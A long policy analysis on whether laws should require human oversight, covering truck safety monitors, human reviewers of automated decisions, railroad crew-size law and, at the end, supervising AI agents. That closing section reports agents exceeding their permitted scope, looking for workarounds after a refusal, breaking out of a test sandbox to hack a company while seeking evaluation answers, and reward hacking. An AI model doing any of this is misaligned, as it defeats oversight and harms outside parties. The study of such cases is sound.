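| Per million miles | Immature system | Mature system |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures | 10 | 0.1 |
| Share that the monitor catches | 80% | 30% |
| Accidents prevented | 8 | 0.03 |
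| Accidents caused by mistaken takeovers | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total accidents without a monitor | 10 | 0.1 |
| Total accidents with a monitor | 2.05 | 0.12 |

In the immature system, the monitor prevents about four-fifths of all accidents, and the mistaken takeovers hardly matter. In the mature system, the monitor prevents 0.03 accidents but causes 0.05, so the total number of accidents rises by a fifth. This happens because there are far fewer accidents left to prevent, while the monitor's mistakes are no more common than before.

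More generally, a monitor reduces accidents only if the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the monitor catches is greater than the rate of accidents from mistaken takeovers. If the monitor catches 30% of failures and causes 0.05 accidents per million miles through mistaken takeovers, the break-even point is about 0.17 failures per million miles, or one every six million miles. Nobody has good real-world figures for mistaken takeovers, so the break-even point could be much higher or lower. If monitors almost never cause accidents, they might never do net harm.

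The cost of a monitor could become hard to justify well before the monitor does more harm than good. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a monitor costs $35 an hour and a truck averages 50 miles per hour. A million miles of monitoring then costs $700,000. In the immature system, that is about $88,000 for each accident avoided, which is a bargain if the accidents are serious. If the system had 0.2 failures per million miles and the monitor caught 30% of them, the monitor would still do slightly more good than harm, but each accident avoided would cost $70 million. A state could save far more lives by spending that money on safer roads.

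Waymo may already be near this stage. Its figures imply only about three crashes with serious injuries in 271 million miles, so a perfect monitor in every car could have prevented at most about three. It might also have prevented some of the roughly 180 crashes that caused any reported injury. But nearly half of those were front-to-rear collisions, and if the pattern from 2019 still holds, another driver usually hit the Waymo car from behind.

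A requirement should therefore end for each system when that system is good enough, and a fixed date is a poor guide to when that happens. Colorado's second bill would have expired in September 2031 for every truck, whether its software had driven 100 million safe miles or was new. An industry-wide waiver like Florida's has the opposite fault, because it exempts a newcomer's first fully autonomous vehicle along with Waymo's.

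Regulators would need a lot of evidence to tell the two apart. As a rule of thumb, if a fleet drives some distance without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below three divided by that distance. To show that a system has fewer than 0.1 dangerous failures per million miles, a company would therefore need 30 million miles without one. California requires 500,000 supervised test miles for heavy vehicles. Even if all of them were free of dangerous failures, they would only rule out rates above about six per million miles, and at that rate a monitor could still prevent many accidents.

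Companies don't have to rely on mileage alone, though. While monitors are still on board, a company can simulate what would have happened without each takeover, as Waymo did, to estimate the failure rate without letting the failures hurt anyone. It could also stage failures on a closed course to measure the share that monitors catch, although people who expect a test are likely to be more alert than someone on their 74th loop of the same route.

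A regulator would also need to be able to bring monitors back, because a software update or a move to a snowy city could make a good system perform worse. Texas can already do this for commercial vehicles by suspending a company's authorization, though the threshold for suspension is high and the process can be slow. A regulator with access to a company's takeover and crash data could act sooner, before anyone was seriously injured.

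## Whether people who review automated decisions correct them

Reviewing refused loans or insurance claims is easier in some ways than monitoring a self-driving truck. The reviewer sees one case at a time, can usually take more than a few seconds over it, and doesn't have to stay alert for an emergency that may never come. But it is harder to judge whether the output is right, because a wrongly refused loan can look just like a rightly refused one, whereas anyone can see that a truck heading toward a pedestrian has to stop.

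Reviewers can show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. This includes following bad advice (an error of commission) and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission). *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies this distinction to clinical work. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, *underreliance*, by rejecting good advice.

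A reviewer helps only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes 5% of the right ones would fix 50 errors and introduce 45, leaving 95. If the system got only 40 wrong, the same reviewer would fix 20 errors and introduce 48, raising the total from 40 to 68.

### The average result in experiments

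*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It made 370 comparisons of people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. To put different tasks on one scale, it used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

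On average, the combinations of people and AI scored 0.23 lower than the better of the two working alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower) and 0.64 higher than people working alone. AI therefore usually helped people, but an organization that cared only about the measured score would have done better using the stronger of the two alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 below the AI alone. One experiment used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so giving them the final say made the result four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. People identified birds with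 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the software.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as many review rules require. A rule giving an insurer's staff the final say would probably add errors if the insurer's software is already more accurate than the staff, and would probably remove some if the staff are more accurate.

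Comparison with the better of the two is a demanding test, though. An agency often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its software is better, and picking the higher of two noisy scores afterward tends to overstate the higher scorer's ability. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

### Results with generative AI

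*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) is a successor by the same three researchers that covers only generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI scored 0.53 above people alone. Only 171 of those effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone.

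The successor includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the models it covers are probably well behind those in use in December 2026. As models improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, and human reviewers have tended to reduce accuracy on such tasks.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to work through complex written cases and randomly chose which of them could consult GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical evidence, reports that the median score was 76% with the model, barely above the 74% without it and well below the 92% that GPT-4 scored alone. The doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

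A 2025 trial in Pakistan found the opposite failure. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the rest. Because all the doctors had the training, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it didn't prevent the errors from lowering scores.

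Reviewers did better in a cardiology trial. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up details. The cardiologists overseeing the model caught most of them, and together they and the model made fewer errors overall. But the cardiologists were also the ones who reported the hallucinations, so the count may leave out any they missed. They often described the errors as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, which a doctor can check in seconds.

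### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how often specialists catch a machine's errors. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

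| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, by about one point. The radiologists failed to correct most of the wrong suggestions, and they also gave a wrong answer on about a fifth of the mammograms where the suggestion was right.

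At these rates, even the very experienced group would introduce more errors than it corrected in any system that was wrong less than about 28% of the time. For the inexperienced group, the break-even point is about 51%. These figures are rough, because people would probably overrule a more accurate system less often. Sánchez adds that the error rate in the experiment was far higher than in real systems and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

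Using software can also make people more likely to miss what the software misses. In a small British experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI system had failed to flag. Their median detection rate was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them.

AI support helped radiologists in MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two human readings, and their reading workload fell by 44%. But MASAI had no group in which software read the mammograms alone, so the trial does not show how much the radiologists added to the software's performance.

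### Judges and social workers

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on a randomized trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A tool used the arrested person's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release without payment. The judge saw its recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of the cases where the judge didn't see it and in about 25% of the cases where the judge did.

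The researchers looked at two kinds of error, which were requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well without it and releasing someone who then missed court or committed a crime. Nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without it. But the judge saw recommendations in a random selection of cases, so the cases with and without them should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well. If more of those people were released without bail in one group, fewer of them must have faced bail there, so the researchers could still compare error rates between the groups.

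In the Dane County trial, seeing the tool's recommendation didn't change the judge's error rate. But the tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended bail for more people who didn't need it. A rule that a judge must decide therefore probably prevented errors there. An earlier analysis of the trial covered only one judge, so other judges might do better or worse. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the wider research, concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

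*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a larger trial in a Colorado county where small teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, the trial randomized whether a team could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. Among the 4,681 children in the trial, those whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although teams investigated about the same share of reports with or without it.

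The teams didn't simply follow the score, and they investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. The score mostly summarized the family's history with the agency and didn't include the new report, which the team had just heard read aloud. State law requires an investigation when a report clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and whatever the score. A child with a long history may not need one if the new report doesn't describe abuse. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led teams to talk more about how a family's situation had changed.

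Grimon and Mills randomized access to the score but always left the decision to social workers, so the trial directly shows only that the software helped the workers. To estimate what the workers added, they calculated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Their assumptions favored the software. For example, they assumed that children whom only the workers would have investigated would have been no worse off without a visit. Even so, workers with the score did about as well as the software alone or slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. The software alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children, without any sign that this would have protected them better.

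### Denials in 1.2 seconds

A reviewer who doesn't look at a case can't correct errors in the decision. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, and The Capitol Forum examined internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Cigna's PxDx system checked whether the company accepted the test or treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, a company doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

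At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Most people can read about five words in 1.2 seconds, hardly enough to cover a patient's name and diagnosis. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 doctors for the two months.

Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files. Cigna called that description incorrect and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In a later court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

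Many states already required a doctor to review medical denials, but Cigna had a financial reason to keep those reviews short. According to former executives, the ordinary process, in which a nurse and then a doctor review a claim, can cost a few hundred dollars per denial. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Proper review by a doctor would probably have cost more than the denials saved, which would have given Cigna good reason to keep paying for the test. A strictly enforced review requirement can therefore prevent bad denials even if no reviewer ever overrules the software.

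A second review doesn't necessarily correct a careless first one. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though a patient needs the test to document one. An outside doctor then reviewed the records and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

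### When review helps

The most important condition for correcting an automated decision is probably that the reviewer has information the software lacks. The social workers in Colorado had heard the new report, and van Terheyden's outside reviewer had his medical record. A reviewer who sees only the software's conclusion can do little except agree or guess. Agencies can protect the reviewer's advantage when they design a system. Grimon and Mills think that keeping some information out of the score reminded workers that their own diligence mattered.

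Reviewers also need time to use what they know. About a quarter of the Colorado decisions took 15 minutes or more, and the score reduced harm mostly in those cases and in others that were complicated for different reasons. Extra time might not help much with simple cases, so an agency could let reviewers finish those quickly and give them more time for hard ones.

The teams had full authority to decide, and nobody faced professional consequences for ignoring the score. At Cigna, by contrast, doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, so a doctor who stopped to question a denial would have looked slower. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage independent judgment. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following bad AI advice, or for ignoring good advice.

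Reviewers seldom find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten described experiments that told participants the correct answers. Where people received explanations of the AI's output but no feedback, people and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two working alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above, though the uncertainty range included zero. The studies also differed in other ways, and none randomly assigned feedback, so feedback is promising but not proven to help. It would also be hard to provide in lending, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

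An agency could also improve decisions by asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the software's, then look closely at cases where the two disagree. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either alone because people and AI tend to make different errors. A reviewer who has already seen the software's answer may just repeat its errors. Recording a separate decision first takes longer than checking a finished one.

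Reviewers may also lose skills they no longer use, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share of these procedures in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two three-month periods, so something else may have caused the drop. Even so, agencies that require review should occasionally test whether their reviewers can still do the job unaided.

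### Reasons, appeals and responsibility

A legislature may want a person to explain decisions, hear appeals or take responsibility for them. Accuracy studies don't measure how well people do these things, and a reviewer can be useful for them without being more accurate than the software. Van Terheyden's second denial was wrong, but it included a specific reason, so he could see the error.

An appeal lets people present facts that the software never had, but it helps only those who file one. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and any mistakes among the other 285,000 would stand. A right to appeal is therefore a poor substitute for accurate initial decisions, especially when each person has only a few hundred dollars at stake.

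Even a nominal review can help to establish who is responsible. Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and a federal judge later let some of their claims proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). According to Courthouse News, the judge relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was necessary. Without that requirement, the patients might have had no broken promise to sue over. They sued the insurer rather than the doctors who signed the denials, which avoids the scapegoating of individual reviewers that Green warned about. The case was still unresolved in August 2026, when both sides asked for more time (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

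## Whether legislatures should settle the question in advance

A state can decline to require a person in automated trucks today without deciding whether its regulators may require one in 2030. Governor Polis's vetoes in Colorado left that later decision open, but Florida's statute already rules out such a requirement, even for fully autonomous trucks that nobody has built yet.

Evidence that human supervisors perform badly mostly bears on whether to require them today. Waymo's crash record is a good reason not to require monitors in its current cars, but it doesn't show how well a new company's truck will drive, or whether a monitor would help there as monitors did in Waymo's own cars in 2019. Because this evidence can't establish that supervisors would be useless in every future system, the case for removing officials' power to require them has to rest on how officials would use it. Neither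 crash data nor studies of reviewers measure that.

American railroads have decades of experience with decisions about whether to require a minimum number of crew members and who may require it. In 1981, Congress took away some states' power to set the size of train crews, and the federal railroad regulator has since reversed its position on whether to set a minimum.

### The 1981 ban on state crew laws

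In the 1970s, Congress created Conrail, a government corporation, to take over failing railroads in the Northeast and Midwest. It added a clause on staffing in August 1981. The clause, *45 U.S.C. § 797j* (2013), bars any state from requiring Conrail to employ "any specified number of persons" for a particular task. It also bars states in the affected region from imposing such a requirement on any railroad there. The region covers 17 states, the District of Columbia and parts of neighboring states.

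This is an anti-mandate law in the strict sense, but it binds only states, so a federal agency can still require a second person on every train.

The ban removed some rules that had outlived their purpose. In 1984, a special court for disputes under the Conrail law held that the ban overrode an Indiana statute requiring firemen and brakemen. Firemen originally tended the fires of steam locomotives, which American freight railroads had almost entirely replaced by 1960.

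In 2019, Illinois required at least two people on freight trains, with the stated purpose of improving public safety. The special court had suggested in 1994 that a crew law concerned only with safety might survive. But in *Indiana Rail Road Company v. Illinois Commerce Commission* (2021), Judge Edmond Chang of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that the clause has no exception for safety. Unions pointed out that Conrail no longer operated in Illinois, but Chang said the ban still applied.

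Chang noted that Massachusetts and New Jersey had laws that let officials require a second person only after a hearing or specific safety findings, and suggested that this might be why nobody had challenged them. Railroads later challenged a crew-size mandate in New Jersey. The Association of American Railroads' *AAR v. Jain Complaint NJ* (2026) relies on the 1981 clause, among other federal laws.

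Ohio's two-person crew minimum faced a challenge under the same clause. The state enacted it in March 2023, a month after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, and the railroad association sued a day before it was due to take effect, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. According to Transport Topics' *Railroads Challenging New Ohio Minimum Staffing Law*, the state argued in part that Congress can't burden some states more than others without good reason.

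The train that derailed in East Palestine had three people on board, so Ohio's rule wouldn't have prevented the accident. The ban may therefore have made little difference to Ohio's safety in this case. But it would still have applied if investigators had found that a second person would have stopped the train in time.

### What the federal agency knew

In July 2013, a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety in the United States, asked an advisory committee whether crew size affected safety, but the committee's working group couldn't agree. In March 2016, the FRA proposed a minimum of two people for most trains. Two-person crews were normal by then, down from about five people in the 1960s. The engineer drives, and the conductor manages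 the train and deals with unusual problems.

The FRA admitted that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It relied mainly on two accidents and six research reports. In one accident, the Lac-Mégantic disaster, Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew was a contributing factor. The other was a collision in North Dakota in which both trains had at least two people on board, and crew members helped contain the fire afterward. The reports covered topics such as teamwork, fatigue and mental workload but didn't show that one-person crews had more accidents.

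In May 2019, the FRA withdrew the proposal because it still had no such data. It had 17 years of accident records but couldn't determine from them that a second person would have prevented any of the accidents involving one-person crews. Although it could have simply withdrawn the proposal, the agency also declared that no regulation of crew size was appropriate and that it intended to displace the crew-size laws of the nine states that had them.

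California, Washington and Nevada challenged the order, and the Ninth Circuit threw it out in *Transp. Div. of Int'l Ass'n-SMART v. FRA* (2021). The court held that the public had received no warning that a proposal to require two-person crews might end in an order against state laws requiring them, and that missing data couldn't justify the order. Not knowing whether one-person crews are less safe gives a federal agency some reason not to require a second person, but no reason to stop a state from doing so. One of the three judges would have relied only on the lack of warning.

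The court also noticed that nobody files a report when a second crew member prevents an accident. The accident records therefore can't show how many accidents second crew members prevented, just as Tesla's crash reports can't show how often its monitors helped.

The Ninth Circuit described the FRA's order as a "maximum one-person crew rule", which is misleading because railroads could still have put two people on every train. The order was an attempt at a national anti-mandate rule, and it proved much weaker than an act of Congress. Chang first struck down Illinois's crew law in 2020 because of the order, then struck it down again under the 1981 clause after the order fell.

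The FRA proposed a two-person minimum again in 2022 and adopted it in April 2024, with exceptions. A small railroad could keep a one-person operation that was at least two years old. It could also start a new one by notifying the FRA, if the train carried no hazardous materials. The largest railroads needed the FRA's approval, as did any railroad that wanted to start carrying hazardous materials on a one-person train.

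The agency's evidence had improved little. The agency reconsidered the research reports it had found insufficient in 2019, and cited longer trains and the limits of a new automatic braking technology. It also cited the rate of accidents caused by human error, which rose more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. But the largest railroads already ran all their main-line trains with at least two people, so many of those accidents presumably happened with a second person on board.

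First-hand accounts were more persuasive. A former engineer described a young child on the track who didn't respond to the train's horn and bell. The conductor ran onto the front of the locomotive to warn the child, which the engineer said saved the child's life. Such accounts show that a second person sometimes prevents a death, though not how often.

Railroads challenged the rule and lost 2–1 in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*, which the Eleventh Circuit decided on August 11, 2026. They argued that the FRA may issue safety rules only "as necessary", so it needed evidence that a second person was essential. The majority read the phrase as letting the agency decide when to issue rules and what they should cover, and added that waiting for statistical certainty would mean waiting for many one-person trains to crash.

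Judge Branch dissented, partly because the FRA had reached the opposite conclusion from largely the same evidence without adequately explaining why. Branch also objected that the agency's cost estimate, $6.6 million over ten years, left out the second person's wages. The majority answered that railroads could avoid this cost by getting approval for one-person crews. Branch has the better argument on wages, since the FRA conceded in court that it expected two-person crews to remain the norm.

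The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, a union, praised the Trump administration for defending the rule, although the FRA had withdrawn the earlier proposal during President Trump's first term. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule* is misleadingly titled but correctly reports that the court rejected all seven of the industry's arguments. The railroad associations were considering their options. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Full Crew Railroad Regulation 2-1* predicted requests for review by the full court and then by the Supreme Court.

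### Arguments for and against removing the power

The FRA's record supports the industry's argument about investment. A railroad that began planning one-person trains in 2016 would have seen a proposed minimum, a withdrawal, a court ruling against the withdrawal, a final rule and another court ruling within about ten years, with hardly any new safety data. A company deciding whether to build trucks without a driver's seat could face the same uncertainty.

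A statutory ban reduces that uncertainty but doesn't end it, as the lawsuits over the 1981 clause show. A law that set clear conditions for operating without a person might be nearly as good for investors, because they could estimate the cost of meeting them before building anything.

Companies also want the same rules in every state, which is a reason to let one national body decide, but not to forbid the requirement. The FRA expects its two-person rule to displace state crew laws, so railroads may get a uniform national requirement that they oppose. For trucks, section 31141 already lets a federal agency review state safety laws one at a time.

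The strongest argument for a ban is that officials may require people in order to protect jobs, then keep the requirement after the jobs have lost their purpose, as with Indiana's firemen. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *NTUF Files Brief Against FRA’s Costly Two-Person Crew Mandate* accuses the FRA of catering to unions, and Reuters reported that the 2024 rule followed a fight by unions to maintain crew levels. More than 98.5% of about 13,500 public comments supported the FRA's proposal, so an agency that responds to commenters would face heavy pressure to require a second person.

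Bans can outlive their purpose too. Congress passed the 1981 clause to help rescue a railroad company, and 40 years later the clause blocked a safety law in a state where that company no longer ran trains. A state can't repeal a federal ban, and the legislators who can may have little reason to reconsider it until something goes wrong. Bills introduced in Florida in 2026 to narrow that state's own ban died in committee.

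Opponents of a ban also want governments to be able to learn from accidents. The railroad cases only partly support this, because the public and politicians can draw the wrong lesson. The Lac-Mégantic and East Palestine accidents both led to rules requiring two-person crews, but investigators didn't establish that a one-person crew caused the Lac-Mégantic accident, and the East Palestine train had a crew of three. The power to respond to an accident is more useful if officials must first find out whether a person would have helped.

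A flat ban also treats very different operations alike. The 1981 clause covers both a short rural line and a freight train nearly three miles long. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that help would be slow to reach a disabled train on a mountain pass in winter, however good the railroad's emergency plan. The FRA's 2024 rule at least distinguishes railroads by size, cargo and experience with one-person crews. Trucks will vary too. Smith's testimony that safety is hard to judge in advance applies especially to companies with no record.

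The balance between these arguments depends partly on how quickly a legislature could repeal a ban. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials who keep the power to require oversight have a 60% chance of imposing a useless requirement that costs $200 million before somebody lifts it. Leaving them the power then has an expected cost of $120 million. Suppose also that under a ban there is a 10% chance that a system develops a fault a human supervisor could have dealt with, causing $500 million in harm before legislators repeal the ban. The ban's expected cost is $50 million, so it is the better choice. If repeal takes three times as long and the harm triples, the ban's expected cost rises to $150 million and it becomes the worse choice, although supervisors are equally useful in both cases.

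Legislators can also settle the matter in advance by requiring a person. Transport Topics describes a federal proposal, the Railway Safety Act, that would require by law at least two crew members on every freight train. If the law allowed no exceptions, the Federal Railroad Administration couldn't approve a one-person crew even if a railroad proved it was safer.

### Four alternatives to a flat ban

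Suppose a new company's ten automated trucks have driven 200,000 miles without a dangerous failure. By the rule of thumb for failure-free driving, this record excludes only failure rates above 15 per million miles. Then a software update makes the trucks slow to recognize vehicles stopped on the shoulder at night, and one narrowly misses a tow truck. A person in the cab could probably see the tow truck's flashing lights in time to brake, so a human monitor would be useful until the company fixed the software.

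| Rule | During the first 200,000 miles | After the near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ban on requiring a person | No person required | Regulator cannot require one |
| Requirement with an expiry date and a study | Person on board | Person stays until the expiry date |
| Safety case | No person if the regulator accepts the case | Person returns if the regulator withdraws acceptance |
| Regulator must first show a benefit | No person required | Person returns once the regulator has evidence |
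| Requirement that lapses at a stated safety record | Person on board | Person stays and the count restarts |

Under a flat ban on requiring human oversight, the regulator might still be able to order the trucks off the road, but it couldn't let them run on the condition that someone is on board. A ban intended to help the company could therefore stop the ten trucks from running at all.

A legislature could require a person in the cab until a set date and order a study in the meantime. If a truck developed a fault a month after the requirement expired, nobody would have to be in the cab, and legislators would need to pass a new law to restore the requirement. The expiry date, such as 2031 in Colorado, has no connection to how well a particular truck drives. The study could also be inconclusive. The Federal Railroad Administration spent years on crew size without learning whether one-person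 crews were less safe, partly because its accident form didn't record how many people were in the controlling cab. In 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended adding that information. A law that requires a study should therefore also require companies to report every time a person takes over from the automated system and what would have happened otherwise.

Legislators could put an expiry date on the ban instead. Companies would get, say, five years of certainty, and the ban would then lapse unless legislators renewed it. This would have suited the 1981 clause, since Congress would have had to reconsider it once Conrail recovered. An expiry date wouldn't help in the example if the near miss happened in the ban's first year.

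The FRA's approval process for one-person trains is a working example of a performance standard or safety case. A railroad submits a risk assessment, the public has 60 days to comment, and the agency normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition. The railroad must show that one person would be "as safe or safer than" two, and must report safety data every year after approval.

A legislature copying this for trucks would have to choose the comparison carefully. The safety case in the BUILD America 250 Act would compare a driverless truck with a human-driven one. A test like the FRA's would compare it with the same automated truck with a human monitor aboard, which is much harder to beat while the software is immature. The new company could hardly pass either test on 200,000 miles alone, so it would also need simulations and data from supervised driving.

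After the near miss, the regulator could withdraw its acceptance, because the company's claim that its trucks recognize stopped vehicles would no longer be true. This works only if the company has to report near misses promptly. An annual report like the FRA's could arrive eleven months late. The standard also gives the regulator considerable discretion. Railroads called the FRA's test "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice", though the Eleventh Circuit found that they hadn't supported this claim.

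A legislature could require the regulator to show that a rule has a benefit. This is close to the reading of "as necessary" that the railroads wanted. The court rejected that reading, so a legislature that wanted this duty would have to write it plainly. It would also have to say what counts as evidence. The FRA could never have adopted the 2024 rule if only accident statistics counted, but the duty would restrain an agency very little if first-hand accounts were enough.

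On the first day, the regulator would have no evidence about the company's trucks, so the trucks would run with nobody on board when they most needed a monitor. After the near miss, the regulator could stage the same situation on a closed course and measure how often a monitor braked in time. The tests might take only a few weeks, but the trucks would still be passing tow trucks at night in the meantime. An emergency clause could solve this by letting the regulator immediately require a person on board for 90 days while it ran the tests.

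A legislature could require human oversight only until a system reaches a stated safety record. Suppose a company had to show, with 95% confidence, that its automated trucks had fewer than one dangerous failure per million miles. It would need three million miles without one. At 100,000 miles per truck each year, that would take three years with ten trucks but about eight weeks with 200. The rule would therefore favor large fleets, and companies would have an incentive to collect their miles on easy roads in good weather. Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring a minimum share of the miles at night, in rain and on busy highways.

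In the example, the person would still be on board when the fault appeared, and the count would restart after the repair. But if the update had arrived after three million miles, the requirement would already have lapsed, and the law would need a way to revive it.

A legislature could require a human monitor for each new system until the system reached a specified track record, and give the regulator an emergency power to bring the monitor back for up to 90 days if a specific fault appeared later. To keep the monitor longer, the regulator would have to publish evidence that monitors catch that fault. The company would know from the start how it could remove the monitor, and it would be hard to preserve the job after it stopped being useful.

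## Human-oversight requirements for advanced AI

An oversight requirement that ends once a system reaches a stated safety record suits trucks, because regulators can count the miles driven. There is no obvious equivalent measure for *AI agents*, which are AI systems that can use tools, for instance to run code, send messages or buy things. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions it sampled, and most of the evidence about supervising agents also comes from programmers.

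People who supervise AI agents do much the same jobs as safety drivers and claims reviewers. Some are in the loop and approve each action, while others are on the loop and interrupt when necessary. The main findings about those jobs should therefore apply to supervising agents. People are more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare, and reviewers correct little when they see only the system's conclusion. The specific numbers don't apply, because agents differ from vehicles and case files in ways that mostly make supervision harder.

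### How agents differ from trucks and case files

A Level 4 truck drives itself only under set conditions, and its maker can test it under those conditions. Agents have no such limits by default. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. A company can confine an agent to certain files or accounts, but that only limits where it works. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside their permitted workspace and still did more than anyone had asked. A truck also stays where it is after a monitor stops it, while an agent may look for another way to do the task after a user refuses permission.

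Agents also sometimes leave their permitted workspace. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Data on the safety of agents is also poor. Waymo can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. For agents, one of the larger public records is Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. It rates 121 of them as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the tasks that went well, so the collection can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Developers' own data is incomplete too. Anthropic,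 for example, can't reliably tell which of its customers' API requests belong to the same agent's session.

Agents are slower than Knight Capital's trading software, but they still produce plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can read them properly.

A supervisor may be unable to judge an automated system's result even with plenty of time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, although participants could inspect every step the agent took. The task required only arithmetic with a few ticket prices, which any participant could have done alone, and checking a long legal analysis or a large program would be much harder.

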